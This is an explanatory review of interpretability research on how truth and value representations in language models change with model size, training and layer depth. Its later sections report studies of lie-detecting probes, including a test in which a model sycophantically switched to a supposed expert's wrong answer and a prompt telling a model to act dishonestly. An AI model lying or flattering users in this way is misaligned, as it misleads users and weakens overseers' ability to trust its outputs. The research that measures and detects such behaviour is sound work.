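# Do language models' representations of value scale differently from their representations of fact?

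## What would it mean for values and facts to scale differently inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing. That writing isn't labeled for what is true or good, but researchers can still recover from the numbers inside a trained model whether a statement is true, whether a text is positive, whether an act is wrong and, to some extent, which of two outcomes the model prefers. Being able to recover these four kinds of information doesn't show how each changes as models grow. If representations of value and fact improved together, a model with more knowledge would also have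 a clearer representation of what people care about. If they didn't, a model could represent one much more clearly than the other.

### Activations, layers and directions

A model processes text in layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the usual picture: each token carries a list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. Writing h for the list and ℓ for the layer,

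h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms it. The list has the same length at every layer, called the model's width. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and a width of 2,048.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one piece of text. A text has many tokens, so researchers must choose how to get a single list from it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses the list at the punctuation mark that ends a statement. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the lists for all the tokens.

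A list of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and much of the work on facts and values assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. Moving a point along the "true" direction, for example, should make the model treat the text as more true. The strong version of this linear representation hypothesis holds that all concepts work this way, and the weak version holds that some do. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one. So when a search for a direction fails, the model may still represent the concept, but not as a direction.

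### A worked example

Suppose a model has width two. Two true statements produce activations at (5, 4) and (7, 6), and two false ones at (1, 3) and (3, 1). The mean of the true points is (6, 5) and the mean of the false points is (2, 2). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (4, 3). This difference in means serves as the model's "true" direction.

The direction also serves as a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation. Here the weights are 4 and 3, so a point (x, y) scores 4x + 3y. The true statements score 32 and 46, and the false ones score 13 and 15. The point halfway between the two means scores 26.5, a natural cut-off that classifies all four statements correctly. A new statement at (4, 5) would score 31, so the probe would classify it as true.

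Marks and Tegmark use this construction and turn the score into a probability with a logistic function. When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, they also multiply by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which gives less weight to directions along which activations vary for reasons unrelated to truth. In the example above that matrix is the identity, so this correction has no effect. The more common method, logistic regression, searches for weights that classify the training data well. It is often about as accurate, but the direction it finds can tilt away from the concept's own direction to avoid interference from another feature.

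Suppose the same procedure, applied to good and bad acts, gives the direction (0, 2). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. For the truth direction (4, 3) and (0, 2), that is 6 / (5 × 2) = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. A third concept with direction (3, −4) would have a cosine of 0 with truth, so moving a point along that direction would not change its truth score.

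Cosine similarity can also test whether a direction summarizes its own data well, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses it this way. For example, subtracting (1, 3) from (5, 4) gives (4, 1), and subtracting (3, 1) from (7, 6) gives (4, 5). The average of these differences is (4, 3). Its cosines with them are 0.92 and 0.97, so it describes both pairs well, though differences in real data are seldom this closely aligned with their average.

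In 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of 0.2 between two directions is much larger than chance would typically produce. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, whereas two arrows drawn at random on paper often have a cosine as large as 0.6.

### Three kinds of growth

"Scale" in this literature can mean the number of parameters or the amount of training text. Papers often also report results by layer depth, which looks similar on a graph but is not a measure of scale.

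Studying scale by parameter count means comparing different models. OLMo-2 7B has 7.3 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, while its smaller relative has 1.5 billion parameters, 16 layers and a width of 2,048. Comparing the two therefore varies parameter count, depth and width together.

To study the effect of more training text, researchers can compare checkpoints, which are copies of a single model that its developers saved during training. Ai2 published 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2 1B, covering about 76 billion of the roughly 2.2 trillion tokens that the finished model had processed. Researchers can use checkpoints to find an onset, the point in training at which a probe first passes a set accuracy. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.70 for accuracy averaged over all layers.

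Depth refers to how much processing a text has undergone inside a finished model. No learning happens between layer 3 and layer 10, because the model's parameters are fixed. Since models differ in their number of layers, researchers usually match relative depth, comparing layer 7 of 16 with layer 14 of 32. Depth and size are easy to conflate because Marks and Tegmark saw a similar shift from surface features towards abstract ones as either increased.

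Values could differ from facts along one of these axes and match them along the others. For example, moral words might become readable very early in training, while extra parameters benefit values and facts equally.

### Four measures

Accuracy is the share of texts a probe classifies correctly, ideally texts it did not see in training. Transfer is a stricter measure, the probe's accuracy on a different kind of text. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities might be tested on Spanish translations. High transfer suggests that the probe has found something common to both sets, whereas high accuracy on one set may reflect a quirk of that set.

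Steering tests whether the direction affects the model's output. In the worked example, adding (4, 3) to the false statement at (1, 3) moves it to (5, 6), which scores 38 and is on the true side. In a real model, the researcher adds the direction to the activations partway through the computation and observes the output. Marks and Tegmark follow each statement with the words "This statement is:" and record the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They measure the effect as the fraction of the gap between the false and true statements' averages that adding the direction closes. If false statements average −0.8, true ones average +0.8, and steering raises the false ones to 0, the effect is 0.5.

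Probes with similar accuracy can have very different steering effects. In one of their models, two probes built from the same city statements classified Spanish translations about equally well, but their steering effects on those translations were 0.13 and 0.77. Barez and colleagues treat even a strong steering effect only as a sign of causal influence, because adding a direction may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

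Cosine similarity between directions is the most direct measure of how concepts relate. It makes sense only within one model, because directions from models of different widths have different numbers of coordinates, and even two checkpoints of the same model may have their axes arranged differently. Reblitz-Richardson sorts the possible results for a family of concepts into three patterns: collapse, where all the directions merge into one; isolation, where they are at right angles; and integration, where they are distinct but share a component.

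The cosine between two directions also depends on the neutral sentences and the method researchers use to find them. Reblitz-Richardson built probes for six unrelated concepts, including tense, number and topic. When each concept had its own closely matched set of neutral sentences, the average cosine between the directions was 0.013. When directions for non-moral concepts all used one shared set, it was 0.53, because the shared set adds the same "anything but neutral" component to every direction. On the same moral sentences at the same layer, differences in means gave an average cosine of 0.41, while probe weights gave 0.22. A reported overlap between "good" and "true" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what each was contrasted with.

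### Why accuracy alone misleads

There are 16 ways to label the four points of the worked example with two labels, and a straight line can produce 14 of them. In the remaining two labellings, (5, 4) has a different label from the three other points, and no line can separate it from them because it lies inside the triangle they form. With any one point removed, a line can produce every labelling of the remaining three. More generally, a flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 or fewer points in every possible way if the points are in general position, meaning that they avoid special alignments such as three on a line.

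Reblitz-Richardson, for example, trains each moral probe on 32 pairs of sentences (64 examples), using the 2,048-dimensional activations of OLMo-2 1B. Each probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, one weight per dimension and an offset. Provided the activations are in general position, a probe of that size could fit the correct labels, the reversed labels, or random labels. Perfect accuracy on the training sentences is therefore no evidence that the model represents morality. For this reason, the paper reports accuracy on held-out sentences and retrains each probe on 200 random resamplings to check whether its direction is stable, which it mostly is from layer 6 upwards. The held-out sets are small, however, and a perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.79.

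This regime is common. *RAPTOR* (2026) checked six datasets, including sentiment and true or false statements about cities, at each of 28 layers. In 152 of the 168 combinations of dataset and layer, a linear classifier could split the training texts without error.

A linear probe can fit more arbitrary labels on a wider model, which is a problem for any claim about scale. A counting theorem from the 1960s implies that randomly labelled points in d dimensions have a 50% chance of being linearly separable when there are 2(d + 1) of them. That is 4,098 texts for a model of width 2,048 and 8,194 for one of width 4,096. If 6,000 texts are labelled by coin toss, a probe on the narrower model will almost certainly fail to fit the labels and a probe on the wider one will almost certainly succeed, even though neither model has learned anything about them.

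Testing on held-out texts exposes a probe that has only fitted random labels, since random labels do not generalise, but it does not fully remove the effect of width. A wider activation can represent more features separately, so a linear probe may find a concept more easily there even if a narrower model holds the same information in a more tangled form. *A surprisingly simple technique to control the pretraining bias for better transfer* (2023) reported this in image models, where linear probes did much worse than nonlinear ones on narrow representations. This effect may not be equal for facts and values. Probes may score 98 per cent on an easy sentiment task in every model, while their accuracy on a harder factual task rises with model size, and the contrast would then reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

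Held-out accuracy can also be misleading because the test texts usually share the training texts' quirks. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100 per cent cross-validated accuracy at layer 32, but the format of the tasks explained the whole result.

The most likely quirk in a dataset about values is vocabulary. "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" differ in one word, and a classifier that only counts words can learn that "betrayed" goes with the moral label. The accuracy of such a classifier is the lexical floor. Reblitz-Richardson computes it with TF-IDF, a standard method that weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in other texts, and puts both sentences of a pair in either the training set or the test set. The floors for four datasets in that study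 ran from 0.59 to 0.86, so the same probe accuracy could be far above the floor on one dataset and barely above it on another. The important measures are how far a probe's accuracy exceeds the floor and how well the probe transfers to sentences that share almost none of the telltale words.

Control tasks address the same problem by testing the probe. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a difference of 26.0 points, which the paper calls selectivity. A small neural network probe did about as well on the real task (97.3) but scored 92.8 on the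 control, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Correcting for the control can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects to assigning each word a fixed random label, because the resulting task is unlike anything in natural language and a pure memoriser solves it best. The objection is reasonable, and it is stronger for whole statements, where there is no single word to memorise. For statements, the nearest equivalents are shuffling the labels or scoring a direction that carries no information about the concept. To compare models of different sizes, a researcher would have to run such a control on every model and compare the margins over the control.

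Even then, the wording of the prompts can determine whether a score rises or falls with model size. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions separating "this is a test" from "this is ordinary use", computed as differences in means. The study wrapped identical task texts in 36 combinations of framing and scored four Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The score rose with size under one framing (correlation +0.94), stayed flat under another (−0.02) and fell under a third (−0.82). The trend was positive for 21 framings and negative for 15. Two directions from the same framing had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while pairs from different framings averaged 0.37. Differences between models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variation in the score.

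Four models is a small sample, and awareness of testing may well be harder to define than truth. But each framing's trend largely reproduced when Noël recomputed it on separate halves of the test items, so noise is unlikely to explain the trends. Researchers build many directions for truth and morality in the same way, usually with one set of wordings. A single finding that values scale faster or slower than facts therefore deserves suspicion until someone has repeated it with other prompts.

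### Knowing, marking, recognising and preferring

"Fact" and "value" each cover more than one ability. Factual knowledge in the weakest sense is the ability to complete a sentence correctly, for example "The city of Paris is in" with "France". Marking a statement as true is more demanding, because the model must represent true and false sentences differently whatever their form. The two abilities can conflict. After "The city of Paris is not in", the large model LLaMA-2-70B still rates "France" the most probable country, even though that makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark confine "truth" to the factuality of plain statements. They exclude correct answers to questions, insincere opinions, and compliance with an instruction to answer wrongly, and they concede that their data cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

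On the value side, a model recognises what people call good if its activations separate kind acts from cruel ones, or glowing reviews from hostile ones. This is knowledge about people, like an anthropologist's knowledge of customs she does not share. "Good" also has several senses, including moral, grammatical and economic ones, and *Value Entanglement* (2026) investigates this complication. Preferring an outcome is different from recognising that people call it good. The evidence for a preference is a pattern of choices consistent enough for a researcher to assign each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A model might classify cruelty flawlessly and still show no stable preference against it. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, may differ on this point from models later trained as assistants.

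Recognising moral words isn't directly comparable to marking statements as true, because a model can do the first from vocabulary alone. In a false statement such as "Denver is in Vietnam", the words are ordinary and the falsehood comes from combining them.

### Three hypotheses

One possibility is that models develop distinct mechanisms for value concepts, with their own directions and their own timing. Another is that models derive value from factual knowledge. To represent that giving a child peanuts was wrong, a model may need to represent that the child was allergic and that allergies can kill. A third is that models learn values and facts alongside each other by predicting text, so any difference in timing comes from how frequent and obvious the cues are. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives this third possibility some support for facts, since a truth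 direction emerged from ordinary training in a one-layer toy model.

| Evidence | Values are special | Values derive from facts | Values are learned alongside facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset in training | Separate timetable, even with equal word cues and difficulty | Values follow the facts they depend on | Order tracks frequency and word cues in both domains |
| More parameters | A gap remains after controls | Values improve where the relevant knowledge improves | Curves converge once tasks match |
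| Steering | Changing one leaves the other mostly alone | Changing facts shifts values more than the reverse | No fixed asymmetry |
| Cosine | Low between value and truth | Could be high or low | Depends on how the two co-occur in text |

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) frames the steering test as a choice between two architectures. If separate pathways handle "what is good" and "what is true", an intervention on one should barely affect the other. If both run through a shared core, it should affect both, and the paper argues for the shared core. A shared core would be evidence against special machinery, but would not by itself distinguish between the other two hypotheses. The model might compute goodness from truth, or the shared core might equally be a general signal of approval or assent that developed in training because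 it was useful for both. Evidence that the model derives goodness from truth would have to show an asymmetry between them, or show that judgments of goodness depend on particular facts.

A low cosine similarity between the value and fact directions does not rule out that the model derives value from fact. It can compute a moral judgement from facts in one layer and write the result along an orthogonal direction in the next. Finding no difference between value and fact also does not establish that the model learns the two alongside each other, because small or noisy experiments also find no difference. The peanut case suggests a sharper test, using a model too small or too early in training to have learned about allergies. If moral representation derives from fact, the moral probe should fail on the peanut case but succeed on "She betrayed the woman", and the failure should disappear at the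 model size or training step where models learn about allergies.

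## Do larger models represent factual truth more clearly?

The claim that larger models represent truth more clearly comes from Marks and Tegmark, who studied LLaMA-2, Meta's family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They concluded that models represent truth linearly "at sufficient scale". Meta trained all three models on about 2 trillion tokens, so they differ in parameter count but not in the amount of training text. Later work supports a version of the claim, but suggests that a model's training matters at least as much as its parameter count, and that "truth" covers several directions that do not always give the same result.

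### Statements that are easy to judge

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth across topics, not how many facts it has learned, so they wrote statements that all three models would probably judge correctly. Each dataset follows a single template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" or "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'". Two more datasets compare number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine, one with "is larger than" and the other with "is smaller than". The rest insert "not" into the city and Spanish statements, or join two city statements with "and" or "or".

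The statements are designed to prevent shortcuts. Each false city statement gets a country at random, in proportion to how often that country appears in the true ones, so a statement that ends in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. Each half of an "and" statement is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole is true half the time. The harder tests use existing collections of company facts, common claims and general knowledge, which include some ambiguous statements, such as "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable."

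To decide which activations to study, they ran a model on "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and saved the activations. They then ran it on the same sentence with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and checked whether the model became more likely to output TRUE for the statement. Swaps had a strong effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including its full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The probes use the activation at the full stop because of the effect at the end of the statement.

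### From "eighty" to "true"

Marks and Tegmark first plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data varies most. Unlike a supervised probe, this method doesn't use the truth labels. If true and false statements still separate, truth must be one of the most prominent differences between the activations.

In the 7B model, the number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within both the "larger than" and "smaller than" sets, but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction in both sets.

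A direction representing "the first number is bigger", rather than truth, would explain the result at 13B. The first number is bigger in both "seventy-two is larger than sixty-one" and "seventy-two is smaller than sixty-one", but only the first statement is true. A probe trained on "larger than" statements could therefore score perfectly by using this feature instead of truth, and the error would show only on "smaller than" statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might similarly represent how closely Beijing and China are associated, which would go with truth in statements like "Beijing is in China" and against it in negations like "Beijing is not in China". Across the layers of the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations started out opposite, then became perpendicular, and finally aligned.

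Probes from the 13B and 70B models also generally worked well on datasets they weren't trained on, while those from the 7B model did worse. For example, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison classified Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy in the two larger models with each of three methods.

A "truth" probe could be detecting only how probable the text is. In the 70B model, truth and probability correlate at 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but at −0.63 and −0.89 once "not" is added. One test of this explanation trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual passages that ended in either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. These probes did well on the Spanish translations but worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Probability therefore can't account for the probes that also work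 on negated statements.

### What steering adds

The steering experiments covered only the 13B and 70B models, and all the steered statements were Spanish translations. The figures below are fractions of the gap between false and true statements that steering closed.

| Probe built from | Method | False to true, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 13B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
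| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.01 |
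| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.13 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

With logistic regression, every effect is larger in the 70B model. But the effect measured with the difference in means, excluding the "likely" probes, rose with size in only three of eight comparisons and fell in the other five. The increase in the logistic regression effect for city statements, from 0.13 to 0.55, is therefore weak evidence that the larger model relies more on truth. The difference in means already gave 0.77 on the same statements at 13B, so the smaller model had a usable direction that logistic regression missed.

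The "likely" probe also complicates the steering results, because at 13B it closed 0.70 of the gap from false to true, almost as much as the probe built from "larger than" statements. Truth and probability correlate very strongly in Spanish translations, so they can hardly be separated with this test. Marks and Tegmark called the result surprising and did not explain it. The plots and transfer tests are stronger evidence for their claim that a truth direction grows clearer with size.

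### The problem of "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already raised doubts about such probes. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network that reads a model's late layers, and applied it to a first-generation LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. When they trained the probe on several topics and tested it on another, accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. On negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 0.37 to 0.41 for science facts and 0.43 to 0.56 for company facts. After they added the affirmative versions of the test statements and some other negations to the training set, accuracy reached only 0.53 to 0.63.

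The probe's accuracy was 0.37, and reversing all its answers would raise that to 0.63. It therefore probably found a feature that correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones, such as the association between Beijing and China.

They also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It takes a statement and its negation, gives them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and adjusts the probe to minimise

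(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to every sentence. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also makes both terms 0. In the model's last layer the probe came close to this, averaging 0.97 on affirmative sentences and 0.04 on negated ones. Its accuracy across training runs was between 50 and 57 per cent.

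Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem affects more than one method. Suppose a probe detects "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". The probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is always 1, so the wrong concept satisfies the consistency requirement just as well. Truth labels don't solve the problem, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and people commonly believe most of those. "True and easy to verify online" would also fit the same data.

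A larger model may well represent truth more clearly, but it may also represent what people believe more clearly, and either change would raise a probe's accuracy. Telling the two apart requires testing the probe on statements that many people get wrong.

### Two directions

The failure on "not" has a better answer. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, showed that true and false statements separate in a plane and not along a single line. One direction, g, tracks truth whatever the wording. The other, p, tracks truth in affirmative statements and the reverse in negated ones. If t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, then roughly

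activation = average + t·g + t·s·p.

Affirmative statements therefore separate along g + p, and negated ones along g − p. To estimate g and p, a researcher computes one difference in means for affirmative statements and another for negated ones. Their sum points along g, and the first minus the second points along p.

If g and p are at right angles, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions is (|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²), where |g| and |p| are their lengths. When |g| = 1 and |p| = 2, the cosine is −0.6, and a probe trained on affirmative statements classifies negated ones backwards. When the lengths are equal, the cosine is 0 and the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When |g| = 2 and |p| = 1, the cosine is +0.6 and the probe transfers. This cosine accounts for both Levinstein and Herrmann's below-chance scores and the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw, in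 which the two directions went from opposite to perpendicular to aligned.

Bürger and colleagues found the plane in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-3-8B. Their lie detector, described in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), reduces each activation to two scores, one for truth and one for whether the statement is negated, and uses them to classify the statement. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on 52 scenarios in which a model lies during a conversation. On those scenarios, logistic regression reached 79 per cent and contrast-consistent search 73 per cent. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, its first author accepted that g might be a combination of other features, in which case a detector could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

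The balance between g and p also depends on depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, p accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variation and g for about 0.10. If those shares are treated as squared lengths, the formula gives a cosine of about −0.6. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, the shares were equal at about 0.33. By the middle layers, g accounted for the larger share. Consistent with this shift, probes trained on affirmative city statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards in layers 4 to 10 and correctly in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane is a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. If a study examines only one layer per model, a difference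 in depth can therefore look like a difference in size.

### Size or better training?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the negation test on a series of models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, and counted any result above chance (0.5) as a success. An AUROC of 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

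| Model | Topics with successful transfer to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

They argue that Levinstein and Herrmann's failure came from the model, not the probing method, since all four of their methods agreed closely in the stronger models. As a control, they replaced Llama-3.1-8B's parameters with random ones. Probes that had separated true from false animal facts perfectly then scored only 0.50 to 0.58, so the truth direction was not an artifact of the probes.

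Size alone doesn't explain the order. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same number of parameters, but the count rises from zero for the first to four for the second. Llama 3.1 is a later generation and was trained on far more text. The threshold is also lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B, around the point where Poulis and colleagues found g and p in balance. A later layer might have raised the 8B model's score and narrowed the gap with the 70B model.

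In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a still smaller model from a recent generation, separated held-out true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.938, against an average of 0.588 in a control with permuted labels. A full linear probe reached 0.989. These statements differ from Marks and Tegmark's, so the comparison with LLaMA-2-7B is loose, but it suggests that "sufficient scale" isn't a fixed number of parameters.

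How clearly a model represents truth also depends on the difficulty of the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared simple city facts with counting ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities) and with arithmetic of one to three operations, using Llama and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, truth was readable within a few layers for simple facts but much later for counting and arithmetic, and probes transferred badly to statements whose truth depends on intermediate results. But when the counting task listed only two cities, truth was readable as early as for simple facts, probably because the model could check both cities directly without counting. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct also changed the truth directions, and in some cases improved transfer among the simple facts.

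### Places and dates

Part of the improvement with size might come from models storing more facts rather than representing truth more clearly. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*) studied factual content without using true or false statements. They fed models headlines and the names of places, people and artworks, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude or a date. Each dataset held about 20,000 to 40,000 entries. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates or dates that a probe accounts for on entries it had not seen.

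| What the probe predicts | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
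| Publication date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Scores rise with model size in all six rows, without the kind of reorganisation that Marks and Tegmark saw for truth. The smallest gain is for places worldwide, where the 7B model already did well. The hardest dataset is New York, which includes many schools and local buildings that few people write about. The 70B model gains 0.14 on it.

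These gains probably don't come from width alone. If the 7B model encoded the same information nonlinearly, a nonlinear probe should recover it. Gurnee and Tegmark tried small neural networks as probes, which did about as well as linear probes. On the 7B model, the neural network probes scored 0.204 for New York and 0.467 for headlines, both below the linear probes.

A probe could still place cities roughly correctly if the model represented only which country each one is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn where each country is from the training data and place every city at its country's centre. To test this, the researchers left out whole countries when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance is 0.5 and lower is better. Leaving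 a country out raised the error from 0.071 to 0.170 for the 7B model and from 0.071 to 0.164 for the 70B model. Both are far better than chance, so the models represent more than country membership, but on this measure the 70B model represents location hardly better than the 7B model. Greater size seems to add mostly detail about less familiar things.

Among the Pythia models, an older open family of 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy also rose with size. But it stayed well below LLaMA-2's, even though Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-2-7B are nearly the same size. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect the gap comes from the amount of training text, which was 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for LLaMA-2. Bao and colleagues also found a large difference, on negation, between two Llama models of similar size.

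### One truth or several?

Even in a 70B model, a direction that works for cities and Spanish words may not work for every kind of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested five kinds, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics.

They also built two tests that involve lying. The first concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They asked the model a science question, then asked again after a supposed expert had stated a different answer. They counted a switch to the expert's answer as a sycophantic lie, and the model switched 8.5 per cent of the time. In the second test, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the user's request.

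Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored about 0.55, barely above chance, on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on the dishonest-person data scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it mostly got them backwards. Yet a single probe trained on all the data did well on all of it. The paper concludes that models have both general and specific truth directions. A probe trained on one domain mixes the two, and it fails on other domains if the specific part dominates.

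Their evidence for this comes from erasing directions. In the previous section's example, the truth direction was (4, 3) and the point (5, 6) scored 38. The part of that point along the truth direction is 38/25 × (4, 3), or (6.08, 4.56). Subtracting it leaves (−1.08, 1.44), which scores 0. Every other point also scores 0 after the same treatment, so any probe that still works must be using another direction.

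Ying and colleagues first trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction and repeated the process, which gave several general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction had an accuracy of 0.85 on logic and higher on every other domain. After erasing these shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in a single domain but fell to near chance outside it. This procedure may overstate the number of directions, because erasing a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind, and the next probe can detect it.

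A second test used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. After one kind of truth was erased, probes for the others still classified their own data perfectly, but they now transferred to some kinds of truth and failed on others. So the kinds of truth overlap partially and unevenly. A model fitted to these overlaps assigned most of the weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

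They also found that ordinary cosine similarity predicts transfer poorly. It counts every dimension equally, even those along which activations hardly vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the second weight barely affects the scores, and the two probes score texts almost identically. Weighting each dimension by its variance raises the cosine to 0.998. In the real data, a cosine weighted by the full covariance matrix accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. Probes for "good" and "true" could therefore have a low ordinary cosine and still agree on nearly every text.

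Each example in the ethics data describes an act and adds the verdict "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". A direction that only separated good acts from bad ones wouldn't solve the task, because "This is wrong" is correct for bad acts and incorrect for good ones. The transfer between facts and ethics shows that the model represents correct moral verdicts partly the same way it represents correct statements about geography, but it doesn't show whether the model represents a kind act and a true sentence alike.

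Size made little difference to where the probes failed, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showing a similar pattern to the 70B model. In the base models of both sizes, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies. After post-training, the scores fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. Post-training had moved the representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods, and the authors suggest this may be why assistants flatter more than base models do. In the Qwen models, the change appeared only with a more strongly regularised probe, one trained with a heavier penalty on large weights, so the finding depends somewhat on method.

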